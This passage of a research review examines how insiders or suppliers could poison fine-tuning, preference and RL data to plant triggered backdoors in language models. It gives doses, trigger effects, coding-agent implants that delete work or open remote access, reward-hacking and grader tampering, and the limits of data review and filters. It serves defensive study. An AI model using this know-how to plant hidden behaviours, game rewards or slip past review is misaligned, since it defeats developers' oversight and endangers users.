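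Other models generate much of the data in recent open projects. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a mixture of about 5.27 million examples, 51% of which are mathematics and code produced by distillation, meaning that one model learns from another's answers. For some prompts, the model under development generated ten answers and a teacher model corrected the wrong ones. *Motif 3* (2026) took most of its SFT data from Nemotron, a family of datasets released by Nvidia. Someone who worked on Nemotron could therefore influence a model at a company that never employed them.

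Real conversations supply many of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning datasets. For one version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used prompts from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, along with new prompts for science, instruction following and function calling. They also replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from GPT-4.1. A laboratory with its own chat product can use its users' prompts in the same way. Outsiders can also influence the dataset when agents record examples on live websites, because a page can contain instructions that the agent follows while recording.

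Some datasets cover narrower skills. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a broad SFT corpus followed by separate mixtures for general tasks, agents that search the web and use tools, and agents that write code. The team trains one model on each mixture and later combines the models into one.

### How one contribution reaches the final mixture

Commercial laboratories publish little about who approves an SFT dataset, but the open reports suggest a common sequence. Someone builds a dataset for one skill, and software then checks it. The checks in *InfiX-V1* include fixed rules, code execution, and models that grade answers for correctness and consistency. The team then tests the dataset in a trial mixture. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from a base of 100,000 examples derived from the previous generation's SFT data. Whoever is responsible for the final mixture decides how much of each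 dataset to include, and a program converts the mixture into training files.

Suppose an employee contributes 5,000 examples of spreadsheet work, of which 100 contain a trigger. The employee and perhaps a few teammates know what the dataset contains. The person who assembles the mixture doesn't need to read the examples and may see only the dataset's name, size and effect on benchmark scores. The engineers who start the training run don't need to read them either, and may see only a list of files.

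A colleague who read 200 random examples from the spreadsheet dataset would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one with the trigger, but the chance would be under 1% if the examples came from a mixture as large as Olmo 3's. Reading a contribution before it joins the mixture is therefore a far more efficient way to find the trigger.

The contributor also may not control how much of the dataset is used. If the person assembling the mixture keeps a random 1,000 of the 5,000 examples, about 20 examples with the trigger will remain.

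### The dose for a simple backdoor

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023) used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make the language model T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative, according to Souly and colleagues. That paper and other early studies did not test how the result changed with the amount of clean data, so they couldn't show whether the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset.

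Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Each dataset combined ordinary instructions with the poisoned examples and an equal number of harmful requests that had no trigger and were refused. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

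They summarized the results with a formula. For *n* training examples, of which *b* are poisoned, the estimated success rate is 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*). For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 32 in one of 10,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. With 2.27 million examples, as in Olmo 3, it gives about 35, but this is only a rough guide because a dataset of that size is far outside the tested range.

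In the spreadsheet example, cutting the poisoned examples from 100 to 20 would lower the success rate predicted by the formula from about 86% to 49% in a mixture of 100,000. Random sampling would weaken the implant here but would not reliably prevent it.

When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, it needed more poisoned examples than Llama to start complying with harmful requests. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when the prompt contained the trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the largest dataset, that is less than 0.1% of the data.

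Benchmarks would not have exposed the Llama backdoor. One model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. When the researchers used a similar phrase in place of the trigger, the model refused 93% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered its score on an easy science test from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%, so a laboratory choosing between the two on that score would have picked the poisoned one. The researchers suspect that the poisoned dataset did less damage because it was more varied.

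### Order and learning rate

Shuffling the training data helps an attacker. In the Llama experiments, attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the run, as usually happens when a laboratory shuffles its data. Poisoned examples concentrated at the start were mostly ineffective because clean training followed them. If the learning rate stayed constant, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of the run worked about as well as the same number spread throughout.

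Laboratories often lower the learning rate as fine-tuning proceeds. *Motif 3*, for example, reports lowering it in the final phase of SFT. When Souly and colleagues reduced the rate steadily, poisoned examples spread evenly through the data worked about as well as before, but those placed at the end had very little effect. Control over the order of the examples may therefore add little, as in pretraining.

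Control of the learning rate matters more. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, with 1,000 training examples, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A hundredfold change in the amount of clean data had a smaller effect. But the learning rate also affects everything else the model learns, and teams usually choose it by comparing benchmark scores, so changing it to help an implant could be hard to justify.

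### More complex behaviors

A small number of poisoned examples is also enough for the attack Tan and colleagues studied, in which the poisoned examples contain only harmless replies. They assume the attacker is a contractor, annotator or dataset supplier, and they tested 5 to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. The effect leveled off at about 50 poisoned examples in both Llama models. With the trigger, these models then gave harmful answers to up to about 80% of harmful prompts, and on average did so about five times as often as without it. GPT-3.5 learned to give the harmless reply but usually wrote nothing after it, so the same number of poisoned examples can have very different consequences in different models.

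A behavior that requires judgment seems to take much more data. Lamerton and Roger trained their politician-favoring models on 60,237 synthetic conversations. Much of this data served to keep the behavior narrow, with refusals for cases where the user lacked the relevant extreme views or the politician was someone else. Without these refusals, the 7-billion-weight model showed the behavior in 77% of the conversations meant to activate it, up from 69.5% with them, but also in 22% of conversations where the views were missing and 19% of those about other politicians.

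To test dilution, Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with 7 billion weights. Each model saw poisoned conversations about 48,000 times, but they added ordinary conversations until the poisoned share was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. The behavior appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the matching test conversations, respectively, and the differences are within sampling error. This suggests that the number of times a model sees poisoned conversations matters more than their share of the data. It doesn't show that 48,000 is the minimum, because they didn't try a smaller number in this test.

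These models also showed the behavior only three times in 300 conversations with an automated auditor, so they were less reliable than the percentages suggest. A loyalty that appears mainly in conversations resembling its training data would be hard to find, but it would also be of limited use to the person who planted it.

Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor for comparison. It needed fewer than 1,000 samples to work, but at around 1,024 samples the model also gave the planted response to 21% of inputs that didn't contain the trigger. That rate fell to 1% by 16,000 samples. A short training run could therefore produce a backdoor that works but misfires often enough for ordinary testers to notice it.

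Model size barely affected how often the loyalty appeared. Other research cited by Souly and colleagues found larger models more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. Neither result gives much reason to expect that a frontier model would be harder to poison at this stage.

### Coding agents

An implant in a coding agent can do damage directly, because the software around the model runs the commands the model produces. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to malicious actions, including running an attacker's code on a user's machine.

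Three of the same researchers also worked with Northeastern University on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion weights on about 2,400 solved coding tasks. A trigger in a file or other material that the agent read was meant to make it delete the user's work, leak the user's commands or open the machine to remote control. The team tested this on tasks like those in training and on five widely used software projects not used in training.

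They set the number of poisoned examples as a percentage of the clean ones and paired each poisoned example with a matching clean one, so the poisoned share of the final dataset was lower than that percentage. The ranges below cover both model sizes and, at the two higher doses, all three harmful actions.

| Poisoned examples relative to clean ones | Approximate number | Share of the final dataset | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar projects |
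|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 8% | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25% | 600 | 17% | 86% to 100% | 33% to 63% |
| 50% | 1,200 | 25% | 86% to 100% | 84% to 95% |

These doses are much higher than in the chat experiments, but their implications for a larger dataset are unclear. Syros and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed, so the number of poisoned examples and their share rose together. If only the number matters, 1,200 examples would be 0.05% of a mixture as large as Olmo 3's, and one person could contribute them. If the share matters, an attacker would need to supply several hundred thousand poisoned examples, which would be very hard to hide. The earlier results suggest that only the number matters, but they come from experiments on simpler behaviors.

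The poisoned examples were also conspicuous because they included written reasoning in which the agent acknowledged the trigger and the harmful command. Without that reasoning, success on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less in both models. The larger model still ran the command on 61% of familiar tasks, so testing an implant only on tasks like those in training can greatly overstate how well it would work after release.

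How often the implant worked depended partly on the program that ran the agent. Syros and colleagues created the examples with Anthropic's Claude Code, where the two models ran the harmful command in 97% and 91% of tests. In OpenAI's Codex, which offers the model a different set of tools, they ran it in 37% and 63%. An outsider has to guess which program a victim will use, while an employee usually knows which one the laboratory's own product uses.

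Implanting the backdoor lowered the models' scores on two coding benchmarks by five to seven points. The drop alone might not alarm anyone, because earlier research found that small coding models lose about five points even when fine-tuned on clean data. A short RL phase then restored much of the smaller model's lost performance. The larger model remained seven points behind on one benchmark, mostly because it ran out of time on more tasks.

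Syros and colleagues gave their attacker control of the training method as well as the data. Such an attacker is more like an employee who prepares a complete fine-tuned checkpoint than one who contributes a dataset.

### Why each example has so much influence

An SFT example can show the planted behavior in the same format the model will later use. A pretraining document works less directly, because the model must learn to act as an assistant or agent before most harmful behaviors can appear. This may be one reason 250 documents had no measurable effect in Hu and colleagues' agents, although the dose in the coding experiment was also far above a few dozen.

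The small size of SFT datasets matters more for access than for the dose, given how little the amount of clean data mattered in the Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments. A laboratory building a dataset of a few million examples may welcome a few thousand on a neglected skill, and the contributor can expect much of that work to reach the model, which isn't assured for a few thousand web pages. Less training also remains after SFT to weaken whatever the model has learned.

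Laboratories also train safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, on small datasets that a few poisoned examples can affect.

### What limits an insider at this stage

The implants in Syros and colleagues' study survived RL almost unchanged, but the models received at most 22 RL updates. In *Turing LLM Post-Training*, separate specialist models for code, following instructions, mathematics and agent tasks each received between 240 and 550 updates, and together they produced about 3.1 million scored answers. Another 400 updates then combined what the specialists had learned into a single model.

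That last step could weaken an implant in a way the poisoning experiments did not test. The final model learns from the coding specialist only on the prompts chosen for the combination, so if a poisoned dataset affects only that specialist, an implant whose trigger never appears in those prompts might not carry over. But if the poison was in the SFT data shared by all the specialists, the final model may already contain the implant before the specialists are combined. In *InfiX-V1*, the final model starts as a merger of several SFT models, so an implant in just one of them could be diluted.

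Laboratories also rebuild their SFT data between versions. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older models' responses, which would have removed any behavior planted in those responses, even if nobody had noticed it. However, the new mixture still drew on the previous generation's data, so a poisoned example that nobody replaced could have reached the next model. *Motif 3* reports training a preliminary model to find mistakes in agents' work, then starting again from the pretrained checkpoint. An implant in the preliminary model's weights could have reached the final model only if it had also affected the new training examples.

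The risk of being identified is probably the strongest deterrent for insiders. A dataset of 5,000 spreadsheet examples usually has a named owner, a script that produced it and a short list of people who edited it. If someone later finds a trigger in the dataset, investigators have few people to question, whereas a poisoned web page could come from almost anyone. The owner could blame a contractor or the model that wrote the responses. The laboratory could test that explanation only if it had kept the original submissions.

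## Preference data, reward models and reinforcement learning

A supervised fine-tuning (SFT) example contains the words the model should learn to write. In preference training and reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from judgments about answers. Someone who tampers with those judgments can change which behavior training strengthens, but has less control over the exact behavior that results than someone who tampers with SFT examples. However, one change to the code or instructions used to make the judgments can affect every answer scored with them.

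### From a judgment to a weight update

A rater, who may be a person or another model, marks one of two responses to a prompt as better. Many laboratories use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. For each pair, training reduces the following loss, in which *r*₁ is the score of the chosen response and *r*₂ the score of the rejected one:

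loss = −ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and the reward model scores a refusal at 2 and a set of instructions at 0. If the rater chose the refusal, the loss is 0.13 and training widens the gap slightly. If someone flips the label, the loss is 2.13 and training narrows the gap. Each label's push on the gap is proportional to 1 − σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), which is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the flipped one. The flipped label pushes about seven times as hard because it contradicts what the reward model has already learned.

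Correct labels on similar prompts normally outweigh a few flipped ones. If one label in ten is wrong, the refusal still ends up scoring higher, by ln 9 (about 2.2). A trigger removes this protection because an attacker can flip the label on every pair that contains it. The reward model can then learn to prefer the instructions when the trigger is present and the refusal otherwise.

In the RL step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A flipped label affects the released model only through those scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It uses the same loss as reward model training, but replaces each score with a measure of how much more likely the language model is to write that answer than it was before DPO. A flipped label therefore changes the language model's weights directly.

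### Doses in the preference experiments

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a malicious rater who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They used about 42,500 public pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. An unpoisoned reward model with 7 billion weights scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. With 212 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of the data, that figure fell to 43% when the trigger was present but was still about 74% without it, so a standard accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning.

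However, 212 pairs were not enough to put the backdoor into the language model. For the backdoor to appear after RL, about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100, had to be poisoned in both the 7- and 13-billion-weight models, though 3% was enough if the researchers ran RL twice over the data or limited the attack to one harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that poisoning 5% might be impractical. That is more convincing for a single rater than for an employee with write access to the stored dataset, who could flip thousands of labels with a script. Poisoning more pairs would still give colleagues more chances to notice.

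The experiment also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the laboratory used the same prompts for the reward model and for RL. If the RL prompts came from elsewhere, the language model might never encounter the trigger during training, so the corrupted reward model could not reinforce the hidden behavior. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added a similar amount of poisoned data to another version of Anthropic's data, with 2,000 poisoned pairs making up 4.6% of the total.

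The effect of poisoned preference data varies widely between models. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 open models with DPO in *PoisonBench*. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs to make models mention a chosen company, politician or political topic when a trigger was present. Averaged over four such targets, the rate of mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were often more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family, but the larger of two Yi models was more resistant.

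The choice of trigger mattered about as much as the choice of model. With the same 8-billion-weight model and the same target, changing only the trigger changed the increase from about 5 points to 97. Triggers that didn't fit the surrounding text tended to work best. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers, and the behavior also appeared for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data. A reviewer who found the original triggers would therefore not know every input that activates the behavior.

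Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with it. They conclude that even minimal poisoning can have substantial effects, but their fitted line predicts only a small effect at low shares. For the same 8-billion-weight model and the company Tesla, a share of 0.1% would raise the mention rate from 0.06% to 0.07%, a relative increase of about 15%. A share of 3% would raise it to about 4.5%.

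*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines attackers who have less access. They are users of a chat product and influence the model only through their feedback on its answers. Poisoning 10% of 2,000 preference pairs had a measurable effect of 11% for the planted answer on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended text. These effects are small for such a large share of poisoned data, but the attack requires no access to the laboratory.

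A model can also learn a preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO run so that a trigger would make the model criticize AI. The trained models assigned higher probability to the planted responses than to the alternatives, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. Testing how a model ranks fixed responses could therefore give a different result from reading its answers.

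### Reward models compared with direct preference optimization

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, report that poisoning 0.5% of the data can backdoor a model trained with DPO, compared with at least 4% for training through a reward model. But the lower figure depends on carefully choosing which preference pairs to poison. When they flipped the preferences in randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed 4% to 5%, about the same as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

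To choose effective pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on clean data and used it to score every pair. The best pairs for one Llama model had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested, so an outsider could not easily find them using a substitute model. An employee who can run trial versions of the laboratory's model therefore has an advantage over a rater in choosing pairs. Rando and Tramèr found that choosing the most harmful pairs made little difference to their reward models, although they used a different selection method.

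*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison because the team trained the same 2-billion-weight model in both ways. The table shows their results for a fixed trigger alongside the earlier ones. All three teams used the same set of about 42,500 pairs but measured success differently.

| Study | Training method | Poisoned pairs | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model only | 0.5% (212) | Safer answer scored higher in 43% of pairs, down from 73% |
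| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then RL | 5% (about 2,100) | Backdoor appeared after one pass |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, random pairs | 4% (about 1,700) | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5 after five passes |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, chosen pairs | 0.5% (about 212) | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5 after five passes |
| Dutta and colleagues | DPO | 1% (about 425) | 67.5% harmful answers |
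| Dutta and colleagues | Reward model, then RL | 1% (about 425) | 62.5% harmful answers |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that DPO is slightly easier to poison. When they used many different angry remarks as triggers and tested the model on new ones, DPO led by about 4 points at the 1% dose and 7 points at 10%. With the fixed trigger, the order was reversed at the 10% dose, with 68.0% for DPO and 70.1% for the reward model. They had also put the poisoned examples into the earlier SFT data. SFT is easier to poison, which may be why a 1% dose worked even through a reward model.

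Training through a reward model probably needs more poisoned labels than DPO, but the tenfold difference in the headline figures exaggerates the gap. It likely needs more because DPO trains directly on the response the attacker prefers, while RL uses answers that the model writes itself. Rando and Tramèr point out that a rater can't choose or label those answers.

Theory suggests that the order could sometimes reverse. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many poisoned pairs an attacker would need under each method. DPO tends to keep the model closer to its starting point than training through a reward model does, and this effect grows as the attacker's desired behavior gets further from that starting point. The proofs assume a simplified model and an attacker who knows the whole training environment,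 so the results are a reason for caution about ranking the methods rather than a prediction for a frontier model.

Souly and colleagues showed that in SFT the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but none of these preference experiments shows whether the same is true of preference pairs. If it is, about 2,100 poisoned pairs might be enough for a dataset of any size, which is fewer than the roughly 2,700 exchanges that the average contributor to Anthropic's feedback platforms produced. If the share matters more, an attacker would need 10,000 of Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs. An employee could reach either total more easily where software assigns the labels. Olmo 3's labels depended only on which of two models had written each response, so one script determined all of them.

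### Graders and environments as access points

Many RL tasks need no reward model because software can check the answer. An insider could change four main things: environments (the files, websites and simulated computers in which an agent works), test cases that determine which solutions pass, grader prompts (instructions for another model on how to score an answer), and reward code that turns the results into a number. In *Turing LLM Post-Training*, for example, a change to scoring code shared by the specialist models could have affected as many as 3.1 million answers.

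Only a few published experiments have used this kind of tampering to give a language model a triggered behavior. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming, and left the grader unchanged. Each added prompt combined a harmful request with a problem that software could check, so that a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the problem.

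After the mathematics training, five models with 3 to 14 billion weights gave harmful answers to 64% to 76% of triggered requests, up from 9% to 25%. Their scores on ordinary tasks were similar to those of models trained without the added prompts, and the overall reward showed no unusual change during training. The same 200 prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes, which is some of the best evidence that in RL, too, the number of poisoned items can matter more than their share.

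The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge makes it easier to detect than the short triggers used in SFT. They tested the attack only as a way to make models comply with harmful requests. The attack did not require access to the grader, so either an employee or a supplier of training problems could attempt it.

Guo and colleagues compared this with poisoned SFT on a model with 3 billion weights. On requests like those in training, the backdoor worked 67.4% of the time with 50 SFT examples and 68.9% with 200 RL prompts. On unfamiliar coding and agent tasks, the RL backdoor worked 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for SFT even with 200 examples. Rando and Tramèr similarly found that poisoned SFT alone did not create a backdoor that extended to new prompts and topics. RL may therefore need more poisoned items than SFT but produce a backdoor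 that works on a wider range of tasks.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the closest experiment to an employee changing the reward itself. They trained an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, rewarding it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems and penalizing it for answering harmful requests written normally. Over 60 training steps, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% for the requests written as mathematics problems and barely changed for the normal ones.

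Khursheed and colleagues call control over the reward "a somewhat unrealistic threat model". That is fair for an outsider, but an employee who maintains reward code may have this control. The experiment's other conditions were more artificial. Half the prompts in every batch contained the trigger, so anyone who read a few of them would almost certainly have seen it. The experiment does not show how well a tampered reward works if the trigger appears in only one prompt in a thousand.

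Reward code is also short enough to read, and a condition that changes the score for one kind of input should look odd to a reviewer. Deliberate flaws in tests and environments may be easier to hide because honest mistakes in them are so common. An employee who weakened a test on purpose could plausibly call it a bug. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the same model on flawed coding environments that let it earn rewards without solving the task properly. Its rate of cheating on a separate set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

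*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that model cards for recent frontier models report reward hacking. It proposes a partial remedy. A monitor flags bad behavior during RL, training concentrates what the model learns from that behavior in a separate group of neurons, and the developer then deletes those neurons. This could also remove a hidden behavior planted by an insider if the monitor recognized it, but it would help less if the behavior looked normal to the monitor.

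### What a reward cannot create

RL strengthens behavior that already occurs. In the method Guo and colleagues used, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight are refusals, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, however high a reward the grader would have given a harmful answer.

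In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the behavior started with a probability of 8% per answer. If the eight answers in a group are independent, a behavior with that probability would appear in about half of the groups. At 1%, it would appear in one group in 13, and at one in a million, in about one in 125,000. Tampering with the reward is therefore a good way to make an occasional behavior common, but it is unlikely to introduce one that the model never shows.

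The results with poisoned prompts fit this explanation. Before any poisoned training, Guo and colleagues' model complied with one standard set of harmful requests 2% of the time without the trigger and 18% with it. Poisoned training raised the rate with the trigger to 59%. They had selected prompts that similar models already answered harmfully some of the time, and without that selection the trained model reached only 9%.

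If a model is already able to give harmful answers, a low starting rate of such answers may delay learning rather than prevent it. Khursheed and colleagues also tested models that they had first trained to follow a set of rules, including one against causing harm. These models refused the rewritten requests at the start, but after 60 steps they gave harmful answers to 60% of them, and after 120 steps they did so about as often as the original model. A version trained without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the lower starting rate may not explain the delay.

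The limit is much stricter for a specific command or an obscure loyalty. Hu and colleagues' unpoisoned models never ran the attacker's command, so a reward for running it would have had nothing to strengthen. An employee with access only to reward code could still make an agent more willing to take risks or ignore instructions, because models sometimes do these things already. The employee would probably also need to add examples or instructions to create a precise new behavior.

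A weak implant from an earlier stage could supply the missing behavior. Hu and colleagues' largest model ran the command in 1.8% of attempts when given the rare-string trigger, which might be often enough for a tampered reward to strengthen that behavior. No published experiment seems to have tested this combination. An insider would need access to both stages, or luck, because whoever changed the reward would have to know the trigger.

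### Written principles

Laboratories also have models grade answers against written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. A change to such a document can affect several kinds of training data at once.

A short text can shape several stages of training, as it did for Khursheed and colleagues' rule-following models. Each set of principles contained five rules, including preferences for the United States and for six particular cheeses. One model turned the text into 13,000 to 14,300 training documents, a second wrote about 2,000 questions for SFT, and a third graded answers against the rules during RL. The third model graded about 15,000 answers to questions about the rules alone (16 questions per step, 16 answers to each, over 60 steps).

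After this training, the models almost always preferred an American company to a foreign one and a listed cheese to the alternatives. The original model rarely did either. Khursheed and colleagues warn that the same method could make a model favor any country. But they did not hide the preferences, and models trained on texts that gave reasons for the rules repeated those reasons when asked about their choices. The result shows that written principles have high leverage, but not that they can create a secret loyalty.

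It would be hard to hide a rule in a set of principles that many employees read and outsiders can compare with earlier versions, especially a rule that mentioned a trigger or favored one person. A small change in wording might go unnoticed and still shift many judgments, though its effect would be hard to predict. Principles are therefore better suited to spreading a general bias than to creating a precise backdoor.

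The grader may receive something other than the published text. A laboratory might give it a summary, an extract or extra instructions for a particular task, which far fewer people may read. Comparing the grader's full prompt with the approved text would reveal any unexplained difference, but not a bias in a grading model that is given the correct text.

Later training can also weaken what the principles taught. Khursheed and colleagues found that further RL often reduced their models' preference for the United States but mostly left the preference for cheeses intact. When they kept rewarding adherence to the written rules on some prompts but rewarded harmful answers to the rewritten requests, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65% after 120 steps. So good written rules don't protect a model from a bad reward elsewhere in the same run.

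### Suppliers of labels and environments

Outside companies provide some of the labels and environments, so their employees have access without working for the laboratory. Fu and colleagues observe that model owners usually don't know the full history of their preference data, regardless of whether people or other companies' models produced the labels. In the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. If a different person ranked the answers, no single rater would control both the trigger and the label.

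A supplier of RL environments can have more influence than a rater, because one environment may contain the tasks, the files an agent sees and the tests that score its work. The laboratory could keep control of the reward code, but research on robots and game-playing agents suggests that this may not be enough to prevent backdoors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) summarizes earlier attacks on such agents, which typically inserted triggers and altered the rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a malicious supplier planted a backdoor without changing or even seeing the rewards.

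That attack worked at least as well as traditional ones in simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers did not test it on language models, whose environments are very different, so it is weak evidence about how easily a vendor could compromise a coding agent. The attack does show that checking only the reward code can miss tampering, because the vendor still controls what happens after each of the agent's actions.

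## What review of training data can detect

To catch a poisoned item in a dataset, a reviewer has to find it and recognize that something is wrong with it. Finding it gets harder as the dataset grows. Recognizing it can also be hard, because some recent attacks use examples that look harmless even to a reviewer who knows how the attack works.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose *k* of the *N* items in a dataset are poisoned and a reviewer reads *m* items at random. Each pick is clean with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so the chance of seeing at least one poisoned item is

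1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*

The table assumes that 250 items are poisoned, as in the gibberish experiments in pretraining, and that a reviewer reads 1,000 items. The dataset sizes are illustrative.

| Dataset | Chance of seeing a poisoned item in 1,000 | Items to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 10 billion documents | 0.0025% | 120 million |
| Mid-training, 100 million documents | 0.25% | 1.2 million |
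| SFT, 100,000 examples | 92% | 1,200 |

One person reading a document a minute without a break would take about 230 years to read 120 million documents. A small team could read 1,200 SFT examples in a few days.

Using 250 poisoned examples at every stage exaggerates the contrast, because an attacker would need different numbers at different stages. About 35 may be enough for a simple backdoor in SFT, which would cut the reviewer's chance of finding a poisoned example from 92% to 30%. In pretraining, Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 short documents to implant a harmful command, which would raise the chance to 5%. SFT data is still much easier to check by reading.

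These figures also assume that the reader recognizes every poisoned item. If a reader recognizes only one in ten, the 92% falls to 22%. Almost anyone would notice a page that turns into random characters, but a technical paragraph that states a false rule about a file path, or a harmless reply to an odd request, would be much easier to miss.

Reviewers can find poisoned items more easily than by random reading if they know what those items tend to have in common. A fixed trigger has to appear in many of them, so software can search for words that are far more common in a new dataset than in ordinary text. This search works well for a rare string but poorly for a trigger such as a common topic or a date.

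### What a filter does to the dose

Software can check every item, so the limits of sampling no longer apply, but computing power is still a constraint. Having a large model read a corpus once takes about a third of the computing power needed to train a model of the same size on it, by the usual rule of thumb. Laboratories therefore tend to use small classifiers for pretraining data, and large models are practical as reviewers only for smaller datasets.

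If a filter removes a share *t* of the poisoned text, an attacker who needs a dose *d* to get through has to submit *d* / (1 − *t*). Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a dose of about 287,000 tokens. The attacker would have to submit 29 million tokens if the filter catches 99% of the poison, and 287 million if it catches 99.9%, which is still only 0.00029% of the corpus.

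Their starting dose is too low. They multiply 250 documents by 1,150 tokens, but the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000. The 1,150 figure may come from adding the midpoints of two ranges in the paper's description, 500 for the ordinary text and 650 for the gibberish, but the first range is in characters and the second is in tokens. With the correct dose, the attacker would have to submit 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus, so the conclusion still holds for this kind of backdoor.

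It is much weaker for harmful behaviors. If an implant needs 500,000 documents whatever the size of the corpus, a filter that removes 99.9% of them raises the number an attacker must publish to 500 million. At about 200 tokens each, those documents would make up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. An outsider would find it very hard to publish that much text unnoticed, so the filter would be a serious obstacle.

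The calculation also treats every poisoned document as equally likely to be caught, but documents written in the same way will probably mostly pass or mostly fail. An employee who can test documents against the real filter can rewrite them until they pass, and then hardly needs to increase the dose. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an employee could also weaken the filter itself. That employee, or one who adds text after filtering, would not need to increase the dose at all.

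No filter for pretraining data is known to catch 99.9% of poison. The filters that laboratories describe publicly mostly remove spam and poor writing, and Graf and colleagues found that these barely distinguish poisoned pages from ordinary ones. After text extraction, the filters removed 94.5% of pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of comparable pages with their original comments.

### The cost of false positives

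Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter never removes clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. False positives can make a filter useless for finding an attack in a large corpus, even if the same filter works very well on a small dataset. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. In a corpus of 10 billion documents with 250 poisoned, it would flag about 10 million clean documents, and only one in 40,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. In an SFT dataset of 100,000 examples with 250 poisoned, it would flag about 100 clean examples, and over 70% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

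Measured error rates are much higher than 0.1%. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on instruction data. On a clean dataset, a language model that looked for suspicious themes wrongly flagged 7.8% of the examples, and a simpler filter based on word frequencies flagged 3.6%. At 3.6%, a laboratory filtering 10 billion clean documents would lose 360 million of them.

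A filter trained to find attacks is likely to make more mistakes on computer security, political argument and unusual code, so a laboratory that deleted everything the filter flagged could end up with a model noticeably worse at those subjects. If the mistakes were random, deleting the wrongly flagged items might do little harm, since developers already discard most of the pages they collect. Having staff review flagged items loses less data but is practical only for smaller datasets.

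### Which data gets more scrutiny

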